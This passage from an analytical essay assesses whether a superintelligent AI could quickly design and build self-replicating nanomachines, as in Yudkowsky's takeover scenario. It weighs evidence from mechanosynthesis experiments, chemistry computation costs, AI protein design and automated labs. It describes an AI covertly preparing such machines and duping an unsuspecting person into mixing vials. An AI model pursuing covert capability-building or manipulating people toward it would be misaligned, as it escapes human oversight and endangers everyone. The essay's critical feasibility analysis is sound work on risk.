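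Yudkowsky took his rate of over a million operations a second from Drexler, who based it on calculations like these. Drexler also concluded that a factory could make a kilogram of products in under three hours, and that a production system could double its capital stock in about the same time. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, set out to check the book chapter by chapter and judged that its mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower or weaker. Rintamaki also found that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments.

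### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of the design was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he made two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a chemical reaction involves about ten atoms at once, and a machine controlling all of them would need more fingers than there is room for, because the fingers are made of atoms too. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would bond to the fingers and not come off.

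Drexler replied in an open letter, the first of four in a published debate that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would guide whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes put reactive molecules together precisely without fingers.

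Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but the enzymes that chemists know work in water, and a machine that works in water can't make anything that water destroys. He wrote that living things make wood and bone but cannot make steel, a crystal of silicon, or most other materials of modern technology. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

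Drexler replied that his factory would contain only computers, conveyors and positioning arms, with no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming nanobots. He noted that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and argued that controlling the position of molecules would let them make more. Smalley, unpersuaded, wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that the right reaction requires all the atoms involved to move through a particular sequence of arrangements, and that simple mechanical motion controls only a few of the ways they can move. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to form "a very, very short list".

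The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, treated Smalley's acceptance of enzyme-like tools as a concession. Smalley did drop his objection about fingers, at least as a criticism of what Drexler had proposed. His objection about the short list was much stronger. Drexler answered that if some conditions yield the wrong product, an engineer can choose different conditions or a different product. That is a sensible research plan, but in 2003 neither man could cite an experiment showing how often it would succeed.

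The US Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent review. One chapter, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), neither endorsed Drexler's machines nor ruled them out. The committee found that his arguments use accepted science, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds and energy efficiency such systems would eventually reach. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built without showing how to build it, and the tools for building these structures did not exist.

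The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators, two other pieces of visionary engineering. Engineers later built the rockets but have not built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

### Two carbon atoms on diamond

Researchers had already begun to examine the most basic step, placing a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, on a diamond surface and leaving it there. Merkle and Freitas proposed a family of tools for this in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. Each tool consists of small, diamond-like cages of carbon atoms, with atoms of a heavier element such as silicon or germanium at the corners that hold the dimer. Carbon bonds less strongly to these elements than to itself,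 which should make the dimer easier to release.

At the atomic scale, a tool has to hold its load with a chemical bond, so it can't simply let go the way a bricklayer lets go of a brick. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. If the wrong bond breaks, the load stays attached to the tool.

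*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes one of the early simulations in detail. The simulation used density functional theory, an approximate method of calculating the energy of electrons in a molecule. It showed that the loaded tool was stable on its own. When the tool touched the diamond, the dimer bonded to the surface and the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts, so that step would happen readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the dimer behind required overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts. That is nearly 200 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, but a machine can supply it by pulling.

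Pulling the dimer back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit the dimer four times in five, and the silicon tool failed every time. Two tools that met end to end would also fuse, and a tool that brushed against another's side would pull off a hydrogen atom and spoil its own tip.

*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, published later, in February 2006, reported much more favourable results using a more detailed method that simulated the atoms' motion step by step. In these simulations, the germanium tool now placed its dimer successfully at room temperature, and the silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin. A third tool, made with tin, also deposited its dimer but bent out of shape afterwards. The researchers also placed two dimers with a gap between them and fitted a third into the gap.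 According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time.

The same simulations showed that the tool would have to place an isolated dimer within 0.05 nanometres of its target in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Adding a crossbar to the tool's handle halved the uncertainty in the dimer's position, which is equivalent to making the handle four times as stiff, according to the formula for thermal motion.

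titotal found it strange that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. There is a possible explanation. When a machine pulls on a chain of bonds, the bond that gives way first decides the outcome, and the machine's pull pays for any extra energy. The lowest-energy result therefore doesn't have to win. Even so, two simulations by overlapping groups of researchers had given opposite answers about the same basic operation, and only an experiment could show which was closer to the truth.

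### Ten months at Nottingham

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, tried despite being a sceptic. In a long 2004 critique of Drexler's ideas, he had called even the dimer reaction "practically near-impossible". But he thought it deserved a proper test, and the proponents agreed. His project began in October 2008 with about $3 million of funding over five years.

Moriarty's group planned to use an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very sharp tip. They spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. In emails to titotal, Moriarty attributed this to problems with the tip and with preparing the diamond surfaces. The microscope produces clear images only when the end of its tip has the right arrangement of atoms, and the tip often loses it. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond is too hard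 for that, so the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones, which need little more than heating to about 1,200 °C and cooling again.

The group had more success after switching to silicon. They learned to flip a tiny mechanical switch on the surface by pushing it with the tip, which is a form of mechanosynthesis but adds no atoms. They never tried to place a dimer on diamond.

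The Nottingham work is weak evidence that diamond mechanosynthesis is impossible. The researchers gave up because they could not see what they were doing, before they reached the chemistry that Smalley and Drexler had argued about. The work is better evidence that calculations miss practical problems. None of the simulations covered how to repair a microscope tip, and that problem was enough to stop the project. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to finish its first three stages, up to assembling parts in huge numbers, by 2023. That year, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

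### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Work on the subject picked up again two years later, when CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, published a series of experiments with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced the method and reported using it to pull single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface.

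An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample and measures a tiny electric current across the gap. In the inverted version, a silicon chip with a flat end moves over tall molecules that stand on a surface and serve as the sharp tips. Each molecule images the chip and also reacts with it. Chemists can make these molecules identical, so the researchers know exactly which atoms are at the tip, which was not known for Moriarty's tips.

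Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon dimers. They worked in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin, on silicon covered with a single layer of hydrogen. They removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, which left two reactive spots. The molecular tool carries its carbon pair on a germanium atom, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. They removed the iodine, lined the tool up with the two spots and switched off the voltage. They then repeatedly brought the two surfaces together and drew them apart, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until the image changed because the carbon had moved to the chip. Finally, they used a fresh tool nearby to image the result.

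The researchers placed the dimer where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They wrote an "X" with nine dimers, or 18 carbon atoms. They also put a second dimer on top of an earlier one, and the two joined to form a chain of four carbon atoms. Making two such chains side by side took four operations, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so the chance of completing all four without a mistake was about 70 per cent.

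This is the first good evidence on the question the simulations left open. The carbon's calculated bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than its bond to the chip, so the carbon should have come away with the tool at least half the time. Instead, it nearly always stayed on the chip. The experiment shows that a germanium tool can reliably release a carbon dimer, but it doesn't directly confirm the 2006 simulations, which used a different tool and surface.

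The results also bear on Smalley's short list. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon. It deposited carbon in 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent) and often tore out a silicon atom instead. The tool had succeeded 93 per cent of the time on silicon with a hydrogen layer, and the difference was due to that preparation. The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose, replacing its germanium atom with carbon to hold the dimer more tightly and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size.

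Drexler had said that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or the reactants, and here both changes worked. But only a few reactions work in the laboratory so far, including removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a carbon pair and extending a carbon chain. The Nanofactory Collaboration's theoretical scheme for building diamond needs 65 reaction sequences and the nine tools listed in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. Some of these tools exist only to recharge the others.

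Recharging matters because each Ottawa tool works only once. After each placement the researchers move the chip to a new molecule, but a factory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second. Reliability is even further off. Rintamaki puts the assembler arm in *Nanosystems* at about 4 million atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take 2 million steps. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a step could fail only about once in 3 million tries. In the placement that Cowie and colleagues measured the most times, one try in 15 failed. Even 100 successes in 100 tries would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

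A real factory would not need perfection, because it could check its work, discard bad parts and build in spares. Blue and colleagues took a small step toward this when they found a loose silicon atom in the wrong place and removed it. But Blue's and Cowie's groups both work for a company with patents at stake, and Blue's group has kept its underlying data private as the company's intellectual property. No other laboratory has repeated the experiments yet.

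Rintamaki divides progress toward molecular manufacturing into five stages: mechanosynthesis of any kind, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers, and an object large enough to see. The 2026 experiments belong to the first stage and the very beginning of the second. They took place on silicon, and nobody has yet placed a carbon atom on diamond in this way.

### Would stronger bonds make better machines?

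Yudkowsky, who does not insist on diamond, wrote in a comment on titotal's essay that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice mechanically. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds that atoms form by sharing electrons. He has argued in various forms for more than fifteen years that flesh is weak for a reason engineers could avoid. A protein is a long chain whose folds are held together by much weaker forces, which he compares to static cling. A machine with strong bonds throughout, he argues, could cut through living cells as a diamond blade cuts skin.

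titotal objected that this gets biology wrong. The chain of a protein consists entirely of covalent bonds, and some proteins also have covalent links between their folds. Hydrogen bonds do much of the remaining work. Each has an energy of roughly 10 kilojoules per mole, against several hundred for a typical covalent bond, but they act in large numbers, and 35 of them match a covalent bond of 350. An organic chemist who checked titotal's argument pointed out that this is why collagen and Kevlar are strong. Anyone who tries to pull a long strand out of the bundle will snap the strand before it slides free.

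Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest part, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. A protein engineer thought the static-cling picture was literally wrong but captured something important. A protein-like machine that kept its shape through covalent bonds alone would probably survive much more heat and work in many more liquids. Yudkowsky also granted that his explanation does not fit bone. The bonds in bone mineral are about as strong as those in diamond, and bone breaks more easily mainly because it is irregular and full of internal faults.

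He is right that materials much stronger than flesh exist, and nobody in the exchange denied it. It is less clear that a replicator would benefit from using them everywhere. An enzyme holds its molecules with weak bonds, which lets it release them when the reaction is over. The dimer tool had so much trouble because it had to hold its load with a strong bond. Weak bonds also make repair easier. A cell can take a damaged protein apart and reuse the pieces, but a broken diamond part would have to come apart atom by atom. However, the organic chemist noted that some small, stiff catalysts do the same job as enzymes, so flexibility is useful but not essential.

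A better argument for diamond-like materials is their stiffness. Muireall, commenting on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, wrote that the purported advantage of such machines is that they are stiff enough to do the same thing every time. Without that stiffness, parts drift and reactions often fail, so the design needs a whole system for repair and recycling and begins to look like a cell.

Chemists have built molecular machines from softer materials. One British team made a molecular arm that picks up a small molecule, carries it to another site and releases it, driven by changes in acidity. Another group built a DNA robot that targeted tumours in mice. The National Research Council's committee noted in 2006 that biologists had already modified enzymes and other parts of cells to work in conditions very different from those inside a living cell. None of these can copy itself, but they suggest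 that many kinds of molecular machine are possible between bacteria and nanofactories.

### Two sets of guesses

In September 2023, in the comments under titotal's essay, titotal and Kokotajlo each put numbers on these possibilities.

| Is it possible in principle? | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory made of diamondoid | about 80% | 0–10% |
| A replicator of any material that outdoes existing life | 95% | above 95% |

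Kokotajlo and titotal nearly agree in the last row partly because they meant different things. Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive and more programmable than ordinary organisms, while titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and added that nobody knows how much more impressive it could be. A slightly improved bacterium would satisfy titotal's version but would not give an AI the power the scenario requires.

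Kokotajlo and titotal also differ about what makes a diamondoid nanofactory possible. Kokotajlo asks whether any arrangement of atoms would do the job, and his figure is high because there are an enormous number of arrangements and no known law forbids all of them. titotal considers the process of building one, in which every step has to work, and has already seen several steps that look doubtful. Taken literally, the question is about possibility, which favours Kokotajlo's reading, because a step that ruins one design may not exist in another. But titotal's reading is closer to what an AI would face. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory-like machine ever appearing, and only about a 5 per cent chance that it would consist of diamondoid.

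These numbers are guesses, and both men's arguments would support a wide range of other numbers. titotal described them as the personal guesses of someone who does not do experiments. Kokotajlo admitted that he made up a related estimate of what superintelligences could achieve, and said that titotal seemed to be doing the same.

The 2026 experiments should raise titotal's figure somewhat. The essay's case against diamondoid began with the failure to place a single dimer on a surface, and with tools that fuse together or pick up stray hydrogen. Cowie and colleagues placed hundreds of dimers. They avoided the other problems by anchoring their tools far apart and capping each with iodine until it was needed, which would be harder in a factory full of closely packed tools. The experiments give much less support to a figure as high as 80 per cent, because they did not test diamond surfaces, reusable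 tools or moving parts.

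## How quickly could a superintelligence design and build them?

In the scenario in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an AI goes from protein design to general molecular manufacturing in about a week. Engineers normally spend much of such a project finding out why things don't work. To finish in a week, the AI would have to get almost everything right before anyone mixed the first ingredients. Its speed therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiment.

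### Learning from very little data

Yudkowsky argues in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that thinking can replace a great deal of experiment. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice stars changing brightness, one star each second, in a pattern aimed at them. Each change carries one bit of data. After about six weeks they have half a megabyte, which encodes a picture of another world. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the time the third arrives, physicists have worked out a good part of that world's physics.

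The senders are slow, rather unintelligent aliens who seem to be running the human universe as a simulation. The humans persuade the aliens to give them internet access, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post, and the mixture assembles into nanomachines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

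In the story, the humans represent the AI and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky argues that a better reasoner needs less evidence, and that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He accepts that each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Even within that limit, 20 bits are enough to single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. A chain of 100 amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences. About 432 bits, as much data as 54 typed characters, could single out one of them.

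However, a bit of data helps only if it bears on the question. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, calls this wrong or at least misleading. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too little for a webcam to detect, so the video can't be used to tell which theory is right. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering relativity as one hypothesis, which is harder to refute. But an engineer who has thought of several plausible reactions still needs to know which one will happen.

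The limit also leaves out the computation needed to use the evidence. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, could reach the limit but needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky says he would bet against even a superintelligence coming close to the limit, though not at extreme odds.

In the story, the humans make up for the shortfall with time to think. They think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. The millionfold speed-up in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is far smaller and would fit only about 8,000 years of thought into three days. Even in the story, the humans start from experiments the aliens have already done, reading their physics papers and learning more from the experiments than the aliens did.

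### The cost of calculating chemistry

Physicists have known the basic equations of chemistry since the 1920s, but the equations are hard to solve, which limits how much chemistry can be worked out by pure thought. Electrons repel one another, so each one's behaviour depends on the positions of all the others, and an exact calculation has to include every possible arrangement of the electrons together.

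Consider a simplified molecule with *M* orbitals, which are the states that electrons can occupy. Each orbital has room for two electrons, one of each spin. If the molecule has *M* electrons, half of each spin, the number of arrangements is

(*M* choose *M*/2)<sup>2</sup>

This number is about 64,000 for 10 orbitals, 34 billion for 20, and 10<sup>58</sup> for 100, which is far more than the roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms in the Earth. Each extra orbital multiplies the number by nearly four, so a computer a million times as powerful could handle only about ten more orbitals.

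Chemists therefore use approximations. The computing time for one very accurate method, a form of coupled cluster theory, grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms. Doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long. If ten atoms take an hour, a hundred take more than 1,100 years on the same computer.

Density functional theory, the method behind the early simulations of dimer placement, needs much less computing time, but that time usually grows with the cube of the number of atoms. If simulating a hundred atoms takes an hour, a thousand would take six weeks, and the four million atoms in Drexler's assembler arm would take seven billion years.

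Density functional theory takes less computation but is also less reliable. Its errors in the height of an energy barrier are often around 6 kilojoules per mole, enough to change the predicted speed of a reaction about tenfold at room temperature. When two reactions compete, such an error can reverse the prediction of which is faster. Chemists correct their approximations by comparing them with measurements or with more accurate calculations on smaller molecules.

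A designer can avoid much of this computation. Only the few atoms in the arm whose bonds form or break need quantum mechanics. Simpler models can treat the rest as balls joined by springs, with computing time roughly proportional to the number of atoms. A designer can also choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. An AI could run accurate calculations on thousands of small fragments and train a faster program on the results, as chemists already do. Nothing known rules out far better shortcuts, and a large quantum computer would reduce some of the steepest growth in computing time. Still, any shortcut can fail on molecules unlike those it was fitted to, and the AI would need a slower calculation or an experiment to detect the failure.

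Thinking faster does not speed up these calculations, since they run on the same chips as the AI's thoughts. It does not speed up deliveries either. Laboratory work means ordering materials, waiting for them, making the product, preparing a sample and booking an instrument. When a run fails, somebody has to work out whether the fault lies in the theory, the sample or the equipment. The Nottingham group lost most of its ten months of work on diamond to problems like these. A superintelligence could use the wait to plan for every fault it could think of, and would probably need fewer runs than people do, but it would still have to examine a vial to find out which contaminant had got into it.

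### What AlphaFold learned from

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky recalls critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without a planet-sized supercomputer. The doubt was reasonable at the time, because a protein has far too many possible shapes to try one by one. Even if each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes.

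In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as experiments measure them, using an ordinary data centre. The problem had looked hopeless because a protein has so many possible shapes, but AlphaFold 2 did not need to try them all. Its success is a reason to doubt claims that a superintelligence could never calculate some piece of chemistry.

The shortcut came from data, though. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that biologists started in 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by 2020. Most came from X-ray crystallography, in which a researcher must purify the protein and grow it into a crystal before measuring anything. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related proteins in other species, and the differences help show which parts of the protein touch.

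Yudkowsky can fairly answer that the archive already exists, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to spend another fifty years collecting it. That is a good reason to expect fast progress with proteins. It applies much less to diamond-like machines, because mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive. Recent mechanosynthesis experiments amount to some hundreds of operations on silicon. An AI trying to move quickly would therefore have strong reason to start with proteins, as it does in Yudkowsky's scenario.

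### Designing proteins in two days

Designing a protein to do a job is harder than predicting the shape of a known one, but AI has made progress on design too. In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that two Claude models had designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. Binders are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, and designing them usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target.

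The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and picked the best candidates. In one mode, they had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354, or 27 per cent, worked, compared with the field's usual 10 to 15 per cent. On one target, the stronger model had a 40 per cent success rate, while human entrants in a competition had managed 3.7 per cent.

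None of 90 designs against a protein with a notoriously smooth surface worked. On another target, the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic could not explain why. Making and testing the proteins still took weeks. Pinching (2026) concludes in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* that the bottleneck has shifted to experimental validation.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, credits these designs to Claude's skill in running specialist programs that protein designers already use, helped by an instruction document of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on how to run such a project. The models did not derive the designs from the laws of physics. Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000.

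A binder only has to stick to something, but a molecular machine needs many parts that work together. A bacterial ribosome, for example, contains more than 50 proteins and still cannot copy itself without the rest of the cell. Suppose that a machine needs 50 new parts and that each design works 27 per cent of the time. The chance that all 50 work at the first attempt is about 4 in 10<sup>29</sup>. For that chance to reach 50 per cent without any testing, each design would have to work 98.6 per cent of the time.

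If failures were independent, testing 22 different designs for each part would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one working version of each of the 50 parts. That would take 1,100 designs, fewer than Anthropic's models produced in one campaign, and laboratories can test them side by side. An AI no better at design than Claude could then find all the parts in a single round of testing. But failures are not independent, as the smooth protein showed, and parts that work alone may jam or stick together in a mixture. A superintelligence would have a success rate above 27 per cent for each design, but it would need a nearly perfect one to do without laboratory testing.

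Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes another 211 designs that the same two companies tested in October. A newer internal model did the design work, but people still had to make the proteins and test whether they bound to the toxins.

### An enzyme found in a day

AI can search existing data even faster than it can design. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (preprint, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes how the agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

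Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. Its 949 agent sessions examined 3,564 families of possible partner genes and produced 19 reports for people to read. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". The pattern resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.

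Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active. On 7 October, two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the enzyme's function as unknown. Two weeks is not long in biology. Researchers first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and took twenty years to demonstrate what the system does.

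How much Claude did alone is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that, according to a University of Copenhagen specialist, the finding matched work that his own group had shared with Claude. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for the search, but it has little effect on the slower part, which is learning what this system does. The database contained the DNA sequences but no record of their function, so people had to begin finding that out in the lab.

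A designed protein is easier to test than a natural one, because its designer already knows what it is supposed to do and has only one function to test for. The enzyme search is therefore a better guide to how fast an AI can find useful parts in nature than to how fast it can build with them.

### What automated laboratories can do

An AI could shorten the laboratory work by automating it. *Infrastructure First* (2026), a survey of robotic science, reports that a person working by hand rarely runs more than about ten organic chemistry reactions a day. It also describes one automated system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, and another that produced more than two new target materials a day with little human help. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours.

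Identifying a sample sometimes takes longer than making it. An automated laboratory became famous in 2023 after a paper reported that it had made dozens of new materials, and the journal *Nature* later corrected that paper. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that the laboratory did make target compounds, but that nobody should describe the result as a settled discovery of 43 new materials.

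The largest demonstration with a language model directing the experiments came in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 ran a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins using the machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 chose the recipes, the robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next recipes. The cost of the protein fell by 40 per cent. The accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27 per cent higher yield.

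The project ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, according to R&D World. But Blotnick reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* that they came in only six rounds, so GPT-5 could revise its plan based on new results once a month on average. When each design depends on the results of the last one, the number of rounds matters more than the number of experiments. More robots would have allowed more experiments in each round, but the next round would not have started any sooner.

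A better system could eliminate some of that month. In one of Anthropic's tests in August, a Claude model completed an analysis of raw measurements from a chemical sample in under 25 minutes. The contract laboratory's report had arrived four days after the lab's first measurement, although the analysis takes a chemist only 30 minutes to an hour. Much of the delay in ordinary laboratories comes from queueing and paperwork, which an AI with its own equipment could avoid.

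A superintelligence would first need the equipment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that connecting instruments, procedures and data still takes a lot of engineering for each kind of chemistry. Automated laboratories also break down, and Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on machines that work around the clock with people on call to repair them. No automated laboratory of 2026 could take on an arbitrary molecular machine without months of preparation, so an AI that wanted to act within weeks would have to rely on existing services.

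### How many rounds would it take?

Drexler proposed protein design as the way into molecular manufacturing in 1981. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that protein design proved possible but remarkably difficult, which held up progress for 40 years until deep learning removed the obstacle. He also writes that the chain of further developments "remains long". It begins with systems of many proteins and continues through several more generations of materials and devices, each presumably made with the help of the one before.

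Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI setting the pace. Evidence from 2026 suggests that testing is the bottleneck for single proteins, since Claude designed them in days and the tests took weeks. He may still be right about the later generations, because nobody has a complete design for any of them.

Kokotajlo, in his 2023 exchange with titotal, guessed that a million superintelligences might need only a few years to develop such technology. The guess is striking mainly because he still estimated years despite being so confident that such machines are possible. A million minds could explore many designs at once and run many laboratories, but they would still have to wait for each reaction to finish.

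A rough calculation shows what separates his guess from Yudkowsky's week:

total time = generations of machinery × rounds per generation × time per round

Suppose the AI builds four generations of machines, the first made of proteins and the other three of tougher materials. With ten rounds per generation and a month per round, as at Ginkgo, the work takes 40 months, which fits Kokotajlo's few years. To finish in about a week, the AI has to get each generation right on the first attempt. If the first round takes three days because the AI has to wait for deliveries, and its own machines cut each of the next three rounds to one day, the total is six days.

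So Yudkowsky's one-week timeline is theoretically possible, but only if the AI makes no serious mistake in four successive technologies, three of which nobody has ever built. His best reply is that superintelligence might mean getting designs right on the first attempt. Rocket engineers and chip makers sometimes do this, but with mature technologies, after earlier engineers have found most of the ways to fail. The AI would be starting from a few hundred operations on silicon and a large archive of natural proteins.

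A middle case is easier to defend. The table gives the AI three rounds per generation and one week per round, several times faster than the Ginkgo project, for a total of twelve weeks. These are the shortest times that existing practice or plain assumption can support, and the real work could easily take far longer. The twelve weeks begin when the AI is superintelligent and end when it has one working machine that can copy itself, so they don't include the time that machine needs to multiply. Twelve weeks would be too slow for a scenario that unfolds within days, but quick enough for the secret preparations in the 2022 version.

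| Step | What the figure rests on | Shortest defensible time |
|---|---|---|
| Design one set of parts | Claude's 48-hour session, on the simpler task of designing binders | 2 days |
| Have the parts made and delivered | The 72-hour service that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter cites | 3 days |
| Test the parts and explain the failures | Automated tests that take hours, plus one follow-up test; outside laboratories took weeks in 2026 | 2 days |
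| Reach a first working protein machine | Three one-week rounds of design, delivery and testing | 3 weeks |
| Develop three further generations, ending in a machine that copies itself | Three one-week rounds for each generation, an assumption without precedent | 9 weeks |
| Complete the whole sequence | 3 weeks plus 9 weeks | 12 weeks |

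## How fast could such machines multiply?

The first self-copying machine might weigh roughly a picogram (a trillionth of a gram), about as much as a bacterium, and would be harmless on its own. An AI would need an enormous number of copies to threaten everyone on Earth. One tonne is a convenient benchmark because it comes to about an eighth of a milligram per person. Growing from a picogram to a tonne is an increase by a factor of 10<sup>18</sup>, which takes about 60 doublings.

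Sixty doublings take two and a half days if the machines double every hour, two months if they double every day, and fourteen months if they double every week.

The doubling time matters far more than the benchmark. Making a thousand tonnes instead of one would take only ten more doublings, and starting with a milligram of machines would save thirty. The stock also stays small for a long time. If it doubles daily, it weighs about a gram after 40 days and a kilogram after 50, so 99.9 per cent of the tonne appears in the last ten days.

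All these figures assume that every machine never runs short of materials or energy. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes, which would turn one cell into a tonne of bacteria within a day, but they run out of food long before that.

### Factories that build factories

Ordinary industry is a slow replicator. Steelworks, power stations and machine shops can together produce more of the same. If robots did all the work, this growth would no longer have to wait for more workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found that a fully automated economy using American methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year.

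He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry needs. From these he calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if all its output went into growth. Robots would not slow this growth much, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if labour cost nothing, growth would depend on how fast the whole stock of factories, machines and infrastructure could produce more of itself.

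The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds construction delays and costlier mining. The doubling time is then about 1.2 years if factories run day and night with realistic downtime, and nine months if they never stop. Today's economy would need time to reach that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the paper's second part, energy production takes about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second time.

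The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better use of known methods would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. It assumes that industry would drop offices and other things that only human workers need, replace durable machines with cheaper, short-lived ones, and return to production methods from as far back as 1947 that used more labour and less equipment.

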